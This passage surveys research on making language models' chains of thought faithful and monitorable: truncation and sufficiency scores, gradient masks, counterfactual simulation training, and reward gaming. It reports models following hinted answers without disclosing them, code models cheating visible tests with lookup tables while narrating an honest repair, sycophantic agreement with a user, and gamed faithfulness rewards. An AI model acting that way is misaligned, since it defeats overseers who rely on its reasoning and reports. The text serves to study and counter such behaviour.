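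The first, causal importance, extends Lanham and colleagues' truncation test. The researchers cut the chain after each token, make the model answer at once, and record how likely it is to give its original answer:

causal importance = average, over all cuts, of the distance between the answer's probability after the cut and its probability after the full chain

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. The score is about zero for a model that assigns 99% probability to its answer at every cut, and high for a model whose answer becomes likely only near the end of the chain.

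The second measure is sufficiency. A program deletes the answer from the chain. Another model, GPT-4o mini, then follows the remaining reasoning to an answer, once with the question and once without it. The chain scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Yu and colleagues call this a lenient test because a chain can pass with some steps missing.

After training, causal importance was lower on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency was lower on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. This threshold is approximate. On the hardest MATH problems, which were not among the 40 tasks, accuracy rose by only 45 points, yet causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

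Some chains became almost empty. On a task with several grid operations, the model became more accurate while its chains shrank to a general plan with no intermediate grids. On a number puzzle, a small Llama model ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a placeholder from its instructions.

Yu and colleagues suspected that the models could do many of these tasks without a chain, so they repeated the training with a prompt that asked for only the answer. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the models that answered directly were about five points more accurate on average than those that reasoned first. On the other tasks, the models that reasoned first were 18 points more accurate. This fits the serial-depth argument, because training for correct answers teaches a model to use its chain when the task requires one.

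In a smaller Qwen2.5 model, longer chains tended to score higher on causal importance (correlation 0.7) and sufficiency (0.59). Short chains from that model were therefore more likely to omit reasoning than to be well focused.

### Easier to monitor, but not necessarily more dependent

The same kind of training often makes chains easier to monitor early on, which Xiong and colleagues linked partly to greater attention to the prompt. Among versions of their models saved during training, the more monitorable ones also tended to attend less to the chain while writing the answer. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create a "false sense of monitorability", because a model that attends mainly to the prompt may mention the prompt's hints in its chain and still take its answer directly from the prompt.

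Attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses, so they also changed the conclusion at the end of a chain and checked whether the answer changed with it. On most tasks, the more monitorable versions of Qwen3-4B also followed the altered chain more often. For the smaller model, derived from DeepSeek-R1, this pattern held in maths but varied elsewhere. Monitorability and reliance on the chain can therefore improve together, though one doesn't guarantee the other. Unlike Yu and colleagues' models, Xiong and colleagues' models had already learned to write long chains before the experiment began, which may help explain the more encouraging results.

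The instruction-following problems that gave the largest early gains also helped when they came later in training. Qwen3-4B's monitorability score peaked at 0.54 when it trained on maths, code and science, and at 0.64 when it trained on that mixture for 600 steps and then on instruction-following for another 600. The first run lasted only 800 steps, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. In a separate maths experiment, the smaller model averaged 0.21 when trained on hard problems and 0.39 when trained on easy ones. Raising the limit on chain length from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered the score from 0.36 to 0.29. Longer chains went with lower monitorability in this study, but with greater dependence in the other.

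### A few worked examples, or an extra reward

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. For the first, they chose eight tasks on which both scores had ended near zero. They had a stronger model, o3-mini, write step-by-step solutions as if for a student. Their own model learned to imitate the reasoning in these solutions, but not the final answers, and then went through the usual reinforcement learning. These are the approximate scores at the end:

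| Worked examples | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without examples to 50–63% with the larger sets. On the grid task, the model now wrote out the grid after each operation. The original model may have made little use of its chain partly because it hadn't learned to write a useful one for these tasks.

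The second remedy needs no examples. It adds one of the scores to the reward:

reward = score for a correct answer + weight × causal importance (or sufficiency)

Training on either causal importance or sufficiency generally raised the other score too, while accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training. The rise in both scores is useful evidence because they have different weaknesses. A model could raise causal importance by writing a chain that is empty except for the answer on its last line, but that chain would fail the sufficiency test, which deletes the answer. A model could also try to pass the sufficiency test by copying the question into its chain, but the gains remained when the team repeated the test with any restatement of the question removed.

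Neither score would show whether a hint had shaped the reasoning itself. For example, a teacher's wrong opinion could lead a model to write that 7 doesn't divide 91.

### Changing what the reward can reinforce

Jia and colleagues left the reward alone and changed which parts of the model's computation it could strengthen. They write P for the prompt, C for the chain and A for the answer. Information should flow from P to C to A, and their three conditions for a faithful chain become:

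- **Sufficiency:** H(A | C) is low. H is entropy, the uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who knows the chain.
- **Completeness:** I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. I is mutual information, here the amount that the prompt adds to what the chain already reveals about the answer.
- **Necessity:** A depends causally on C.

The formula for completeness is weaker than the condition stated in words. The prompt can't remove more uncertainty about the answer than the chain leaves, so I(P; A | C) is never larger than H(A | C). If the chain fully determines the answer, both are zero, and the formula counts the chain as complete whatever it omits. Model B's tidy proof about 91 would pass, although it never mentions the teacher who decided the answer.

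To estimate sufficiency, the team measures how uncertain a separate model is about the answer after reading the chain. For the other two conditions, they hide either the prompt or the chain from the model as it produces the answer, and measure how far its probabilities move, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

shortcut score = KL(answer given prompt and chain ‖ answer given chain only)

necessity score = KL(answer given prompt and chain ‖ answer given prompt only)

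A faithful chain should have a low shortcut score and a high necessity score. The team also has a second pair of measures, based on gradients. A gradient shows how strongly a tiny change in a token's internal representation would affect the answer:

prompt share = total sensitivity to prompt tokens ÷ total sensitivity to all tokens

chain share = total sensitivity to chain tokens ÷ total sensitivity to all tokens

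If the sensitivities add up to 3 for the prompt, 6 for the chain and 1 for the answer's own tokens, the prompt share is 30% and the chain share is 60%. Because the shares are calculated from totals, a long chain may get a larger share simply by having more tokens, which would complicate comparisons between long and shortened chains.

Jia and colleagues tested four changes to training. In each, the model writes its responses and earns its rewards as usual, and the change applies only when the software updates the model's weights:

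- **Update mask:** the software hides the prompt from the answer tokens during the update, so the model has to learn to predict the answer from the chain.
- **Gradient mask:** the prompt stays visible, but the update can't strengthen the attention links that run from the answer to the prompt.
- **Chain-only gradient:** only the positions of the chain's tokens contribute directly to the changes in the weights.
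- **Adversarial training:** the software distorts the model's internal representation of the prompt in a direction chosen to do damage, which makes the prompt a less reliable source for the answer.

### Arithmetic, code and mathematics

In the first experiment, a small Gemma model solved arithmetic problems that came with a guess from a Stanford professor. The guess was right 75% of the time, so a model could score about 75% without doing any arithmetic. Ordinary training taught the model to follow the guess, but its chains seldom contained the guess. With each of the four changes, far more chains contained it. The chain-only gradient also made the model more accurate when the guess was wrong.

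These counts need some caution because any chain containing the professor's number qualified. A model that follows the professor has to give that number as its answer, so made-up working that ends in it would also qualify. In a more direct test, the team changed the number in the prompt and, separately, in the chain, and compared the effects on the answer. After ordinary training, the number in the prompt had more influence. With the chain-only gradient or either mask, the number in the chain had about as much influence as the one in the prompt, or more.

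The second experiment rewarded models for repairing code so that it passed visible tests. All the models learned to cheat by writing a lookup table, a list of the test inputs and their expected outputs. They passed nearly every visible test but only about 32% of the hidden ones. Models almost never wrote the table in their reasoning chains after ordinary training or training with the gradient mask. Models trained with the other three methods did so much more often. The pattern was similar in models with 4 and 12 billion parameters.

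In one such chain, the model notes that the code reads the dimensions incorrectly, announces a corrected version, and then writes out the table. Anyone monitoring the chain could see the cheating, but the text around the table describes an honest repair.

In the third experiment, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths problems without hints and added wrong hints only when they tested it. The chain-only gradient didn't change the model's accuracy on ordinary problems or make it less likely to follow a hint. When it did follow one, about 90% of its chains contained the hinted value, and the rate at which it openly credited the hint stayed steady during training. The ordinarily trained model included the value and credited the hint less and less often as training went on. Neither model had seen hints in training, so the chain-only model can't simply have learned a habit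 of mentioning them.

These methods target how the answer depends on the chain. They do much less to control how the prompt shapes the chain. A model could still work backwards from an answer the user gave, as Claude did in the cosine problem, write down a false value, and then rely completely on that value for its answer.

### A necessity score that ranked two models backwards

Jia and colleagues checked their faithfulness scores on two existing models before using them to judge the training methods. They used science questions where a hint had changed the model's answer, and four judge models decided whether each reasoning chain acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen3-8B acknowledged it in 89.4% of cases, and a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output acknowledged it in 54.3%, so a good score should rank Qwen3-8B as more faithful.

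The entropy score and both gradient scores differed in the expected direction, but the KL necessity score showed a statistically significant difference in the wrong direction. In a model from the code experiment whose answers were nearly certain, the KL shortcut score rose and fell with the model's confidence, so a change in that score might have been unrelated to shortcuts. The team therefore relied mainly on the gradient scores.

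This check gives those scores only modest support, because a meaningless score would still rank two models correctly half the time. It may also underrate the necessity score, because admitting to a hint and depending on the chain are different properties. A model could credit the professor and still take the answer straight from the prompt. A researcher who used only the necessity score would have reached the opposite conclusion about which model was more faithful.

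### Rewarding chains that help an observer predict the model

Another approach is to reward simulatability directly. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, do this in five steps:

1. Pair each question with a related one. In the main version, the first question contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the second is the same question without it.
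2. Have the model answer both.
3. Show another model, the simulator, the first question with the chain and answer, and ask it to predict the answer to the second.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have an untrained copy of the model rewrite the chain, up to ten times, until the simulator gets it right.
5. Train the model to write chains like the successful ones and to avoid the failures.

The last step minimises this loss:

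loss = −R × log(probability of the successful chain) − 0.4 × R × log(1 − probability of the failed chain)

R gives extra weight to chains that changed whether the simulator was right. The reward requires the model to say that a cue influenced its answer if and only if the cue did, but it doesn't penalise the model for following the cue.

Hase and Potts scored the results with the geometric mean of how often the simulator detected a cue's influence and how often it correctly found none. For GPT-OSS-120B, this score rose by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On one set, about whether one sentence follows from another, detection rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Task accuracy usually fell by only one or two points. Prompting helped much less. Another large model, Qwen3-235B, still scored 25 points below the trained version even when the researchers described the test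 to it.

In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut and suggests that it wasn't. Before training, the model noted the user's opinion in its chain but justified answering "No" by writing that taking the doughnut was only a minor offence. After training, it wrote that it would normally answer "Yes" but would "adjust my response to align with your perspective", and then answered "No".

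Training on rewritten chains barely changed the average length of the model's chains, which went from 137 words to 133. Reinforcement learning without rewriting raised the average to 187 words and took more than ten hours to reach a score that training on rewritten chains reached in two.

The method worked less well when a language model wrote the related questions, for example by changing "most" to "least". The simulator's accuracy rose by about two points. On two of the four sets, the improvement came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, and reading the chain helped the simulator no more than before. There was no improvement on MMLU.

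Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used a simpler reward. They inserted a word or a user's opinion into a question and checked whether it changed the model's answer:

reward = 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion when it changed the answer, or leaves it out when it didn't; otherwise 0

They then measured the correlation between influence and mention, which is 1 when the two always match. For inserted words, it rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. For users' opinions, they report 0.66 and 0.61. The same two figures appear in the paper's results for a different task, in which models only had to say whether an insertion had affected them, so one pair may be a mistake.

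The models in that other task learned from labelled examples to recognise an influence but still left it out when they explained their answers, so recognising an influence and disclosing it are apparently separate skills. Because Cheah and colleagues' models write their explanations after answering, even an accurate explanation can't have helped produce the answer.

### The proposal to train for self-consistency

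Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many failures of language models are visible only when someone compares answers to related questions. They propose rewarding consistency across a whole group of answers:

training goal = ordinary training goal + λ × average consistency of related answers

λ sets how much consistency counts. To score a chain of thought, a tester changes something the chain presents as decisive. The consistency score is 0 if the chain explains how the model's behaviour changes, and −1 if it doesn't.

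Suppose models A and B are both told that a teacher says 91 isn't prime, and both write that it isn't because it equals 7 × 13. The tester then replaces 91 with 97, which is prime, but keeps the remark that the teacher says the number isn't. Model A answers "prime", as its reasoning about factors implies, and scores 0. Model B still follows the teacher, answers "not prime", and scores −1.

B could fix this either by reporting that it follows the teacher or by starting to rely on the arithmetic. Pres and colleagues call the first self-description and the second self-alignment. A developer who wants only honest reports could accept either, but one who wants the model to reason its way to the answer needs self-alignment.

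Pres and colleagues argue for a research programme and raise several objections to it. A model could become consistent by being so cautious that it never contradicts itself, so they would combine the consistency reward with one for helpful, specific answers. They also accept that consistency could make a model too rigid for tasks where context should change the response.

### When the measure becomes the reward

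Any of these scores could stop measuring faithfulness once a model is trained to raise it, because the model may find another way to earn the reward. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, show how easily a reward can target the wrong thing. Their model, Qwen3-8B, reads a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. They used this reward:

reward = (1 if the decision is right, otherwise 0) × (1 + 0.3 × dependence)

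Dependence is 1 if the model's decision changes when the researchers cut its chain short, and 0 otherwise. Training rewarded dependence but did not increase it, and the model was no more faithful afterward on any of the researchers' tests.

The truncation test was flawed because cutting the chain short pushed the model back towards speaking by default. Without a chain, it chose to speak almost every time, including 98.9% of the times it should have stayed silent. When Mendi and Bent replaced the missing text with meaningless filler of the same length, even more decisions changed than after truncation. Much of the apparent dependence on the reasoning was therefore dependence on having a complete chain of some kind. The content had a modest effect, since decisions were closer to the original ones when the first half of the real chain was kept than when filler was used.

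Yu and colleagues' causal importance score also relies on truncation, so it could have the same flaw. That flaw is less likely to explain their gains in sufficiency, because the sufficiency test evaluates the content of the chain without interrupting the model. Mendi and Bent also found that changing the random seed affected the results more than changing the reward did, so a small gain from a single run is weak evidence.

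Hase and Potts also found that giving too much extra weight to disclosures of a cue's influence could make a model follow cues more often, since it can make such disclosures only if cues influence it. Before training, Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions changed their model's answers. They didn't update this record, so the reward may have encouraged the model to describe its earlier behaviour. They checked for some obvious ways to game the reward and found that the trained models didn't copy more of the prompt but did write shorter explanations, especially when they mentioned no influence.

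Tests on unfamiliar material can show whether a model has learned more than its training examples. After Hase and Potts trained a smaller GPT-OSS model on MMLU, its score on new medical exam questions rose from 0.25 to 0.72, and it also improved on science and ethics. GPT-OSS-120B reached 81% on cues that were similar to those in its training but not among them, compared with about 67% after reinforcement learning without rewriting.

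Results were worse when the kind of influence changed. Training on cues didn't help with the more general related questions, and training on those questions didn't help with cues. After training on inserted words, Cheah and colleagues' Llama model showed a weak correlation of 0.18 on users' opinions, but Qwen showed no such transfer. Neither model transferred from users' opinions to inserted words. Even direct training did little for cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. Hase and Potts trained Qwen3-235B on four of these, and its score rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues that favour an answer.

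A model also needs some indication of which influences to discuss. In one variation, Hase and Potts left the cue out of the first question and put it in the second, so the model had to explain how a cue would affect it without being told which cue to expect. If the model described how it would treat a leaked answer key but the second question contained a professor's opinion, the chain did not help the simulator.
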